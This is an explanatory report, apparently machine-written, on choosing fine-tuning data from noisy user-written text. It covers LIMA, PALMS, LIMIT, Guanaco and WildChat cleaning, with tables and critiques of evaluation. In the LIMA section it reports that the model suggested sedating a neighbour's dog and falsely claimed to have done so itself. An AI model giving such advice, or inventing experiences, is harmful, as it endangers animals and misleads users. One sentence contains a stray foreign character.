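# Selecting training data from noisy user-written text: when a small curated subset beats the full corpus, and when it does not

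## Fine-tuning, user-written text and its noise

Data selection is the step in training a language model where developers choose which examples the model will learn from. The available examples are called the pool, and the chosen ones are the subset. Much of the text in these pools comes from ordinary people, in the form of forum answers, how-to articles and conversations with chatbots. It is plentiful and varied, but much of it is wrong, silly, duplicated or irrelevant. In 2023, the LIMA experiment produced a capable assistant from 1,000 curated examples. Researchers have since disagreed about when a small subset trains a better model than the whole pool.

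### What fine-tuning does

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because online text also includes lists of questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on pairs of prompts and responses, teaching it to imitate the responses. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) gives the usual account, in which models acquire substantial knowledge in pretraining and fine-tuning adapts it to a task or to what people prefer.

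The training objective is short enough to write out. For a single example, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use the standard loss: the negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the response, added up over the response. Summed over a pool of N examples, with a weight for each, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log P_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}), \qquad p_i \in \{0,1\}$$

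Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x_i is the i-th prompt, y_{i,t} is the t-th token of its response, and T_i is the length of that response. Setting every p_i to 1 gives ordinary training on the full pool. An example with p_i = 0 has no effect on the model, so selecting data means choosing the weights p_i.

*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (Wan, Zhang and Jin, 2025) frames data selection as a search for the 0/1 mask over the training examples that gives the lowest loss on held-out data after a fixed amount of training. An exhaustive search is infeasible because a pool of N examples has 2^N masks, and evaluating each one properly requires training a model. Practitioners therefore choose examples using a curation signal, a measurable property such as votes, length or a model's score, and hope that it selects similar examples to those the search would have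 found.

The formula also shows why noise does damage. Training raises the probability of whatever the response contains, whether it is correct or wrong, an answer or a joke. Since the sum runs over tokens, a long bad answer carries more weight than a short good one.

### Kinds of user-written text, and what is wrong with them

On question-and-answer forums such as Stack Exchange, one person posts a question, several people reply and readers vote. Developers turn these threads into training data by using the question as the prompt and one reply as the response. Wiki articles need more adaptation because they aren't written in reply to a question, but the title of a how-to article can serve as the prompt. Volunteers for projects such as OpenAssistant wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of conversations, which comes closest to the format developers want.

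In chat logs such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections, users wrote the prompts and chatbots wrote the replies. Fine-tuning an assistant on such a log trains it to imitate an older assistant, so the developer needs to select prompts that are worth answering and have replies good enough to copy.

Noise is anything in an example that teaches the model something other than the intended behaviour. Some noise is visible in a single example. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) lists factual inaccuracies, grammatical errors and inconsistent statements among the defects of web text, and toxic text belongs in the same group. Other text is harmless on a forum but bad for training an assistant. The most popular reply to a question may be a joke. A good answer may open with "as the poster above said" and end by thanking readers for their upvotes, and a model that learns this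 style will refer to posters who do not exist.

Other noise, most plainly duplication, is visible only across the whole pool. Studies that Wu cites found that 3 to 14% of the tokens in web crawls such as Common Crawl recur in near-identical form in several documents. Repetition can be far more concentrated in chat logs. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) counted repeated seven-word sequences in WildChat's opening prompts and found one template that people had used in as many as 81,196 conversations.

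Some of the noise comes from scripted accounts. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) drops every WildChat user with more than 100 conversations, on the grounds that programs often run such accounts. It also removes a family of prompts that ask the chatbot to write instructions for the image generator Midjourney. In the larger WildChat-4.8M, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports large spikes in traffic after September 2024, which coincide with templated conversations that look like calls from software. Filtering out these conversations shrank the spikes by more than half but still left an anomalous number of users and conversations.

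A single prolific human user can have a similar effect. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a filter that removes one such user's output by discarding any conversation that names four characters from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. The filter also looks for chat histories pasted into the first message, which people use to get around the site's limits. Anonymisation also adds noise. *MemBubble* (2026) excludes samples in which a placeholder has replaced a name, because the placeholder can hide information that the reply depends on.

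AI-written text is the hardest kind to classify. A chatbot's answer pasted into a forum is usually fluent and well organised, so a filter for bad writing tends to keep it, along with the chatbot's errors and mannerisms.

### One cleaning funnel, with its numbers

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of cleaning a chat log. It starts from a release of WildChat whose creators had already removed conversations that automatic classifiers flagged as toxic.

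| Step | Conversations left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M as released | 837,989 | |
| Remove exact duplicates | 826,319 | 11,670 (1.4%) |
| Keep English only | 474,405 | 351,914 (42.6%) |
| Remove copied templates | 301,396 | 173,009 (36.5%) |

The duplicate check compares hashes, which are short codes computed from the content of each conversation. The template rule removes a conversation if its first user message contains any seven-word sequence that occurs more than 100 times in the corpus, so it also removes ordinary requests that happen to include a common phrase.

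Filtering kept only 36% of the log, but the rest was not all noise. About two thirds of what was removed was not in English, and someone building a multilingual model would want to keep it.

The choice of filters also depends on what the data is for. Suh and colleagues built their funnel to train a user simulator, a model that plays the user in conversations used to train an assistant. They compute the loss on the user's turns, and their filters do not assess the chatbot's replies. A simulator should learn to produce typos and vague requests, but copied templates are noise because people do not normally write that way. A developer training an assistant on the same log might keep one copy of each template, and would need another filter to remove bad replies.

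Teams that filter the same log also keep different numbers of conversations. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) starts with the same 837,989 records and keeps 285,771 eligible conversations, using similar rules and an extra check for overlap between sources. Naous and colleagues, who inspected the most frequent patterns by hand, kept 384,336.

The template rule removed far more conversations from WildChat-4.8M than from the earlier release. After Suh and colleagues removed duplicates, conversations shared with the earlier release and non-English text, 1,016,665 conversations remained, and the template rule cut these to 247,830. The newer log had almost four times as many records as the old one but contributed fewer usable conversations.

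### Quality, quantity and diversity

Quantity is a count, but quality is harder to define, and Wu finds no consensus on what it means. Nearly all studies use it to mean correctness or cleanness. Some also treat diversity as a sign of quality, while others measure diversity separately. This report separates the two. Quality is a property of a single example and depends on the behaviour the developer wants. Diversity describes how widely a set of examples covers tasks, topics, styles, viewpoints or kinds of language.

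If the template that filled 81,196 WildChat conversations had received a flawless reply every time, those examples would score high on quality and quantity but have almost no diversity of task. Removing the copies would fix the redundancy, but as Wu points out, a set without duplicates can still lack meaningful variation. Diversity can also rise as quantity falls. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) picked 5,000 WildChat users whose traits, as extracted from their chats by a model, varied more than those of a uniform sample.

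### The two baselines

A claim that a small selected subset beats the full pool needs two comparisons. The same model should also be trained on the whole pool (the full-pool baseline) and on a random subset as large as the selected one (the random baseline).

A subset of 5,000 selected examples can beat a pool of 50,000 even if the selection method adds nothing. A random 5,000 might also beat the pool if the pool is repetitive or the training settings suit small sets. *Chasing Random* (2024) reports that selected and random subsets both often beat the full dataset, and that some of the gain may come from not tuning the settings for the full run. By contrast, in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), random subsets of 1 to 15% of Alpaca, a widely used set of model-written instructions, always did worse than the whole.

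If the selected examples beat the random ones but lose to the full pool, the method works as compression. That can be useful when training is expensive, but it gives no reason to think the discarded data was harmful.

*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) includes both baselines, with a budget of 10,000 examples and identical training settings. Selection helped most on noisier pools. On one of these, a Llama 3 model trained on the selected subset scored 4.89 points higher than one trained on the full pool. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) add a third baseline that many papers omit, the model before this training. In some of their settings, even the strongest selection methods failed to improve on it. They also averaged results over three random subsets, because a single subset can do well by chance.

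### Equal epochs or equal steps

An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a training step is one update of the model's parameters. If two models each train for one epoch, the one with the smaller set receives fewer updates. If they train for the same number of steps, the one with the smaller set sees its examples more times. Both comparisons seem fair, but they can give different results for the same data.

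Kopiczko and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model, Olmo3-7B, on worked mathematical solutions written by a larger model, updating the model after every example. The smaller training set is a subset of the larger one, and accuracy is averaged over two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Examples | Epochs | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
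| 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 | 10.6% |
| 25,600 | 1 | 25,600 | 13.3% |
| 6,400 | 4 | 25,600 | 24.1% |

Training on the larger set gives better results when the number of epochs is equal, but training on the smaller one gives much better results when the number of updates is equal, even without clever selection. This seems to be partly because repetition teaches a model to finish. In the main experiment, models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their attempts, while those trained for 32 epochs finished nearly 89%.

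Repeating the data does not always help. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), from the AI company Baseten, studied four customer tasks and found that training for more than about two epochs worsened the loss on held-out data, did not improve judged quality and weakened general instruction-following. Tripling the number of fresh examples lowered the loss in every trial. Both studies used model-written text. Neither result transfers directly to user-written text, because more epochs would also repeat every error in the subset.

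The best subset may depend on the compute budget. In a toy curve-fitting experiment, Wan and colleagues found that examples showing only a simple linear trend produced a better model when compute was limited, but examples covering the full curve produced a better one when more compute was available. A careful comparison therefore uses the same, stated amount of compute for each subset. *TSDS* (2024), for example, treats training on 1% of a pool for four epochs as equivalent to training on 4% for one.

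### Measuring which model is better

The most direct test is to show people two responses and ask which they prefer. This is slow, and the samples are small. Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants and still had margins of about four percentage points on each win rate, so they could detect a 58% win rate but not a 52% one. People also disagree. When three annotators checked whether a model had correctly inferred facts about users, Zhang and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.314 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

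An LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares responses, is cheap enough to use on thousands of pairs. Its known biases include favoring longer responses, its own writing, and responses in a particular position (first or second). Suh and colleagues guard against some of these biases by using different judges for training and testing.

The length bias is a particular danger in data selection because a filter that favours long answers will train a model to write long answers, which the judge may then rate higher for their length. LLM judges can also favour responses that people don't find better. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges widely preferred responses tailored to a user, while human raters found them no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases.

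Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with checkable answers, don't depend on a judge's taste, but they can change for reasons unrelated to the data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the run that scored 68.7, 41% of responses lacked the final answer line that the prompt required, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. They calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 training runs per method. Scores on other benchmarks may vary less, but a two-point gain from one run per method is weak evidence that a selection method helps.

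A benchmark score can also stay nearly the same when a model's behavior changes a lot. Before fine-tuning, the models in this study never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 recorded attempts. Afterwards, they reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, but their accuracy barely changed.

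## The LIMA experiment and other early tests of small curated sets

### OpenAI's 80 examples

Two years before LIMA, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI changed the behaviour of GPT-3, a family of base models, by fine-tuning it on 80 questions with carefully written answers. They describe the work in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology. The other ten covered sensitive topics on which the model had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes of text, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021).

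Human raters scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched positions the researchers had set out in advance. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the base models, and larger models gained more. Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia to see whether any well-written text would have the same effect. On an automatic measure of toxicity, the control models scored between the base models and the fine-tuned ones, so well-written text probably accounts for part of the improvement.

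The quality of the writing affected the quality of the model's output. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself, and the model's output was as weak as her samples, so the team hired a professional writer. In small trials on the largest model, punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question at all mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. These are fairly basic habits, so a model with 175 billion parameters could be expected to learn them quickly. The study had no larger pool to compare against and, unlike LIMA, used no text from ordinary users.

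### The recipe for 1,000 examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment training mainly teaches format and style. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough, provided the prompts vary and the responses share a consistent style. The team collected 1,000 such examples.

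| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

Users of public websites wrote 750 of the examples. wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but, based on average response lengths, about 53% of the response tokens. Since the training loss adds up over tokens, its articles probably shaped the model more than their count suggests, although the team cut off texts at 2,048 tokens.

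For Stack Exchange, a network of 179 question-and-answer sites, the team could automate the selection:

1. They discarded 5 niche sites and split the rest into 75 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 99 on everything else, such as cooking and travel.
2. They drew 200 questions from each group, sampling across sites with a temperature of 3 so that the biggest sites would not dominate.
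3. Within each site, they took the highest-scored questions whose titles made sense on their own.
4. For each question, they took the top answer, provided it had a score of at least 10.
5. They dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers or to the site.
6. They stripped out links, images and other web formatting but kept code blocks and lists.

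Temperature here controls how evenly the draws spread over the sites. In the usual formula, a site with n_i questions gets the probability

$$q_i = \frac{n_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/\tau}}$$

With τ = 1, each site's share of the draws is proportional to its number of questions, and the shares approach equality as τ grows. With τ = 3, a site with 1,000 times as many questions as another gets only 10 times as many draws.

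Only the scores in steps 3 and 4 reflect what readers thought of a post. Step 5 is almost entirely about style, and no step checks whether an answer is correct. The filter rejects a correct answer that begins "I would use a hash table here" because it is in the first person, but accepts a wrong answer in an impersonal voice if enough readers liked it. Zhou and colleagues relied on the sites' voters and moderators for correctness, and used their own rules to make the answers sound like an assistant.

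wikiHow needed less filtering because its moderators already keep standards high. The team picked one of 19 categories at random and then an article within it, used the title as the prompt and the body as the response, and replaced the customary opening "This article" with "The following answer".

The LIMA team选 selected Reddit examples by hand because the most upvoted replies are often jokes, sarcasm or trolling. Taking the top answer, as they did on Stack Exchange, would have taught the model to joke at the user's expense. They used only two communities. In r/WritingPrompts, one user posts the premise of a story and others write it, so an entertaining reply is also a good one, and the team selected 150 of these. From r/AskReddit they took 70 questions for the test set but left out the answers, which they did not consider reliable.

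The researchers wrote 200 more examples in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Preliminary experiments suggested that this consistency helped. Thirteen of their prompts were harmful or malicious, and in response the researchers refused some or all of the request and explained why. The last 50 examples each came from a different task in Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing.

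Building the LIMA training set took more than filtering forum posts. A quarter of the data did not come from user-written text, and people read and chose the Reddit portion. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation of the approach is the effort involved, which is hard to scale up.

### How the model did

The team fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model for 15 epochs, then chose a version from between the 5th and 10th epochs by looking at its answers to 50 development prompts. They had to choose by hand because the loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers kept getting worse while the quality of the model's responses, as graded by ChatGPT, kept improving. Stopping when the held-out loss began to rise would have ended training too early.

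In the main test, crowd workers saw a prompt and two responses, one from LIMA and one from a rival, and marked which was significantly better or that neither was. There were 300 prompts and five rivals. The team made one rival, Alpaca 65B, by fine-tuning LIMA's base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and Bard, Claude and GPT-4 were the leading chatbots of April 2023. The shares below appear in *MetaAI*, a critical forum post about the experiment, and agree with the totals Zhou and colleagues report.

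| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

LIMA clearly beat Alpaca. Its 9-point lead over DaVinci003 and 9-point deficit against Bard are less certain, because the margin of error on each difference is about 10 points if the 300 prompts are treated as independent judgments. LIMA was therefore roughly level with DaVinci003 and perhaps a little behind Bard, and it lost heavily to Claude and GPT-4. This was still a striking result in 2023 for a model with 1,000 training examples and no human feedback.

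The results were similar when GPT-4 replaced the human judges, and GPT-4 preferred LIMA's response to its own 19% of the time. Agreement between GPT-4 and crowd workers was 78%, compared with 82% between pairs of crowd workers, on a measure that gives half credit when only one judge declares a tie.

The researchers also examined 50 of LIMA's responses, rating half of them excellent and finding that 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. Of the 50 prompts, 43 resembled a training example in format. On a set of 20 prompts that didn't resemble any training example in this way, 45% of the responses were excellent and 20% failed. This suggests that the model could generalise, though 20 prompts are too few to establish much.

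LIMA was weaker on safety. It answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely (80%), including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it did worse when the bad intent was implicit. One user wanted to put something in a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking at night. The response recommended a sedating drug and opened with a claim to have used it on dogs before, the sort of forum anecdote that the first-person filter was meant to keep out.

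Two small additions to the data had large effects. The 1,000 original examples were all single exchanges, and in 6 of 10 live test conversations the model stopped following instructions within three turns. The team then wrote 10 dialogues, edited another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained a new model on all 1,030 examples. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The other addition was six examples with detailed formatting demands, such as a product page with set headings. With these, the model could write a marketing plan to a specified outline, which it had failed to do before, even though none of the six was a marketing plan.

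Zhou and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the base model already had the abilities and needed only a little training to use them. They may be right. For data selection, the practical lesson is that coverage matters, since 1,000 good examples left gaps that a few more of the right kind filled. A filter that happened to discard the only 30 dialogues in a pool would have done serious damage, and scoring the quality of each example would not have revealed the problem.

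### What the ablations tested

Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one factor to see how much it matters, on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They used at least 2,000 examples because training was less stable with 1,000. ChatGPT graded five responses to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

LIMA first compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on the filtered set scored 0.5 points higher. The second comparison was between filtered Stack Exchange and 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose answers are good but whose prompts all ask how to do something. The Stack Exchange model scored higher, which the paper attributes to more varied prompts, while acknowledging that the two sites differ in other ways. Finally, increasing the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold did not improve the scores.

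The 0.5-point gain is the best evidence in the paper that selection itself helps, because both sets came from the same sites and had the same size. But the filters selected for votes, length and style together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The grading instructions add to the problem by reserving the top score for responses that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and by rewarding detail from the fourth level up. The length bias described earlier also favors a model trained only on answers of at least 1,200 characters. Formatting can't explain all of the results, though, because wikiHow articles are full of numbered steps and headings, and the model trained on them still scored lower than the one trained on the filtered set.

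None of these experiments trained a model on the whole noisy corpus. The unfiltered arm was a sample of 2,000, close to a random baseline, and the larger sets contained only filtered answers. The results support the claims that filtering helps at a fixed size and that extra filtered data from the same source adds little, but they don't show that 2,000 filtered answers beat all of Stack Exchange. Enough unfiltered data might have closed the 0.5-point gap, or it might have widened it.

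The comparison with Alpaca doesn't fill this gap, because LIMA's data wasn't selected from Alpaca's. Many readers thought it did. The newsletter *Instruction Tuning Vol. 2*, for instance, describes LIMA as beating "the much larger, noisier Alpaca data". Alpaca's examples were written by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003 (DaVinci003 in the table above), so Alpaca 65B had learned to imitate a model that LIMA roughly matched on its own. The experiment shows that 1,000 examples of one kind can beat 52,000 of another, but LIMA's advantage could come from human writing, longer answers, more varied prompts or the style of the responses.

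### Objections and replies

The abstract of the LIMA paper reports that LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, but 25 of those 43 percentage points are ties. *MetaAI* objected that ties inflate the figure, and that "equivalent" is itself generous, since the judges had only said that neither response was significantly better.

To remove the ties, the critic assumed that the strength of a judge's preference follows a bell curve and that judges name a winner only when the preference passes some threshold, equal in both directions. If w is the share of clear wins for LIMA and l the share of clear losses, the share of cases in which a judge would lean towards LIMA if forced to choose is

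$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(w) + \Phi^{-1}(1-l)}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Against GPT-4, w is 0.18 and l is 0.57. The two inverse values are about −0.92 and −0.18, their average is −0.55, and Φ(−0.55) is 0.29. The estimates for the other rivals are 64% against Alpaca, 54% against DaVinci003, 45% against Bard and 34% against Claude. This is a fair way to treat the ties, and in the case of GPT-4 it is kinder to LIMA than simply dropping them, which would give 24%.

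The objection is valid against the abstract's wording, but it weakens the experiment much less, because LIMA still beats Alpaca and is competitive with DaVinci003.

The test prompts are a more serious problem. One group of the researchers wrote prompts for the training data, and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Zhou and colleagues admit in a footnote that the groups had significant contact beforehand and that some shared assumptions show in the data. The critic made the same point about safety, arguing that researchers learn little from failing to make their own model answer unsafely, particularly if they never try the same prompts on rival models. The safety test also had only 30 prompts. The model answered 24 of them safely, so its true rate of safe answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

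*MetaAI* also criticizes the LIMA team for reporting no standard benchmarks. One commenter replied that MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, measures capability, which alignment training is very unlikely to improve. Another thought the whole critique was overstated, arguing that human judgments are generally better evidence than benchmarks, which may be badly designed or may have leaked into the training data, and that competing with GPT-4 at all meant competing with the best model available. The critic conceded that MMLU does not measure alignment but maintained that standard toxicity tests existed and that running the 30 safety prompts on the rival models would have taken a few hours.

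Part of this disagreement is about what "sufficiently" means. Zhou and colleagues infer from their hypothesis that a small set of examples can tune a model sufficiently, but they never define the standard. The critic acknowledged in the discussion that 80% safe answers might be sufficient for them. That would be a poor result for a product with millions of users. A preference test on 300 prompts measures typical quality and can barely detect rare failures, so LIMA's results are compatible with the view that small sets teach a model to answer in a good manner but that reliability has to come from other methods.

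### What benchmarks added

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran the benchmarks that the LIMA team had left out. They fine-tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's data and on much larger sets called Instruct, with 59,300 examples for the 7B model and 56,200 for the 30B model. Both Instruct sets mixed short questions and answers, conversations and academic language tasks. MosaicML, the company behind MPT, had designed them partly to raise benchmark scores. The team evaluated the models on 34 benchmarks and rescaled the scores so that random guessing earns zero.

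On the benchmarks, models finetuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples scored higher than the base models but lower than models finetuned on the Instruct sets, especially in reading comprehension. The Instruct sets did better because their examples resembled the tests, not because there were more of them. A random 5,000 examples from the Instruct set did as well as all 59,300 for the 7B model, and a random 1,000 did as well as all 56,200 for the 30B model.

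The order reversed when GPT-4 judged responses to LIMA's own 300 test prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model to one trained only on LIMA's data, so a figure below 50% is a loss to the LIMA-trained model.

| Training data | MPT-7B | MPT-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset of Instruct (5,000 for 7B, 1,000 for 30B) | 40.9% | 20.5% |
| Full Instruct set | 45.3% | 39.3% |
| LIMA plus the random subset | 65.1% | 46.7% |

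GPT-4 also preferred the LIMA models on 300 prompts from the Instruct test set, which weakens the objection that LIMA won only because its creators had written the questions.

The table shows benefits of more data that the paper's "less is more" message tends to obscure. For the 30B model, training on the full Instruct set did nearly twice as well against LIMA as training on the random 1,000 examples. The extra 55,200 examples apparently helped quite a bit with conversation, even though they didn't improve scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks. For the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the version trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples plus 5,000 random ones over the LIMA-only version about two thirds of the time. Zhou and colleagues had also found that 1,000 examples were slightly too few for a model of that size.

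These figures deserve some caution. Jha and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and GPT-4, the judge, could not declare a tie. The LIMA models also wrote longer answers with more bullet points. GPT-4 is known to favor both features, and the researchers did not check how much length explained its choices.

### Guanaco and the OpenAssistant volunteers

The other much-cited result of 2023 used the volunteer-written conversations of OpenAssistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 people built a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. A prompt could receive several alternative replies, each of which could branch further, so each opening prompt grew into a tree of conversations.

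The volunteers also curated the data by flagging spam, rating messages for quality and helpfulness, and ranking competing replies. They earned points when others ranked their replies highly and lost points when others marked them as spam, and moderators kept a "Trollboard" of the accounts with the most complaints. This process gave the dataset much better labels than a forum's vote counts, but the volunteers were an unrepresentative group. A few very active users wrote a large share of the text, and of 270 survey respondents, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26.

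In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) kept only the top-ranked reply at each point in the OpenAssistant conversations, which left 9,209 examples. They called the models trained on this data Guanaco. Their main contribution was a way to fine-tune large models with less memory. They compressed the base model to 4 bits per parameter, froze it, and trained a small set of added weights. This let them train more than 1,000 models and compare eight datasets. One of the other datasets was FLAN v2, a large collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, from which they took 450,000 examples.

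The tests were MMLU and the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 chat prompts. GPT-4 graded the models' chat responses, and the chat scores are percentages of ChatGPT's score on the same prompts.

| Training data | Examples | MMLU, 7B | Chat, 7B | MMLU, 65B | Chat, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 35.1 | | 63.4 | |
| OpenAssistant, top replies | 9,209 | 36.6 | 87.0 | 62.2 | 99.3 |
| Alpaca | 51,942 | 38.8 | 64.4 | 62.5 | 70.7 |
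| FLAN v2 | 450,000 | 44.5 | 44.8 | 63.9 | 48.4 |

The two tests rank the three datasets in opposite orders at both model sizes. FLAN v2 consists of tasks much like those in MMLU, and OpenAssistant consists of chat. The table is also relevant to the argument over whether LIMA should have reported MMLU. For the 65B model, the size the LIMA team used, these three datasets hardly changed the MMLU score, and the other five the researchers tried lowered it by up to 6.7 points. That fits the commenter's view that such training is very unlikely to improve MMLU. For the 7B model, though, FLAN v2 raised the score by more than 9 points.

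The gap in chat performance is far too wide to be chance, but differences other than dataset size and quality contributed to it. Dettmers and colleagues list a maximum response length of 128 tokens for FLAN v2 and Alpaca and a limit of 512 tokens for OpenAssistant conversations. The FLAN and Alpaca models were therefore never trained to write long replies, which GPT-4 tends to score higher. The models also differed less in how much data they saw than the dataset sizes of 9,000 and 450,000 suggest. At the listed batch size and number of steps, the FLAN run could process only 160,000 examples, while the 7B OpenAssistant run went through its data about three times. Every Guanaco model was trained only on top-ranked replies, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the ranking contributed.

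In an appendix to the paper, Dettmers and colleagues tested size more directly. They cut three large datasets to 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 examples each and trained 7B models for one, two or three epochs. Averaged over datasets and epochs, the MMLU scores for the three sizes were 39.3, 39.2 and 40.0, while the averages for the three datasets ranged from 34.5 to 44.1. They concluded that a dataset's suitability matters more than its size, which is a better summary than the "quality over quantity" slogan the paper helped to spread. FLAN v2 had the best MMLU scores and the worst chat scores, so whether it is high-quality depends on what the model is for. The experiment never went below 50,000 examples, so it can't show whether 1,000 would have been enough.

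Köpf and colleagues saw a similar split when they fine-tuned Falcon-40B, another open base model. They trained one version only on top-ranked OpenAssistant conversations and a second on a mixture of OpenAssistant and other instruction datasets. The first version did better at chat, with a chess-style rating of 1192 against 1053. The second did better on OpenAI's collection of automatic tests, scoring 0.44 against 0.26, and on a programming test, scoring 0.13 against 0.09.

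## Does fine-tuning teach new abilities or bring out old ones?

A set of 1,000 examples can't contain much knowledge, yet LIMA answered questions about subjects its examples never mentioned. Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment shows it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A base model can continue a question as a forum thread, an exam paper or an advert, and on this view fine-tuning mainly gets it to answer as a helpful assistant would.

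### From the hypothesis to small datasets

The argument for small datasets has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining.
2. Fine-tuning only selects the format in which the model uses them.
3. A model can learn a format from few examples.
4. Few examples are therefore enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

The argument assumes that fine-tuning teaches only format. If it also improves reasoning, a small set might teach the format but miss most of that improvement. The argument also depends on what "format" means, which Zhou and colleagues don't define. If it means greetings, headings and length, the hypothesis is easy to test and probably false. Including the way a person works through a problem makes the hypothesis more plausible but much harder to refute.

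There is good evidence that pretraining limits what fine-tuning can achieve. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, so they controlled all the training data. They fine-tuned several 1-billion-parameter models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. A model pretrained only on general web text then solved 6% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one pretrained on an additional 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, solved 21%.

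### Assistant behaviour from a prompt

If fine-tuning only selects a format, a good prompt should do the same job. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much tuning changes. They had the tuned model Llama-2-7b-chat write responses to 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave its base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they became rarer as the response went on.

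This test favors the hypothesis, because the base model is continuing text that the tuned model has already started. After "Thank you for asking! The", almost any continuation is an answer. Token counts are also a poor measure of importance, since one different word can turn an answer into a refusal.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the user's question, containing general instructions and three carefully styled example answers. OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

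| Base model | Plain template, no examples | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

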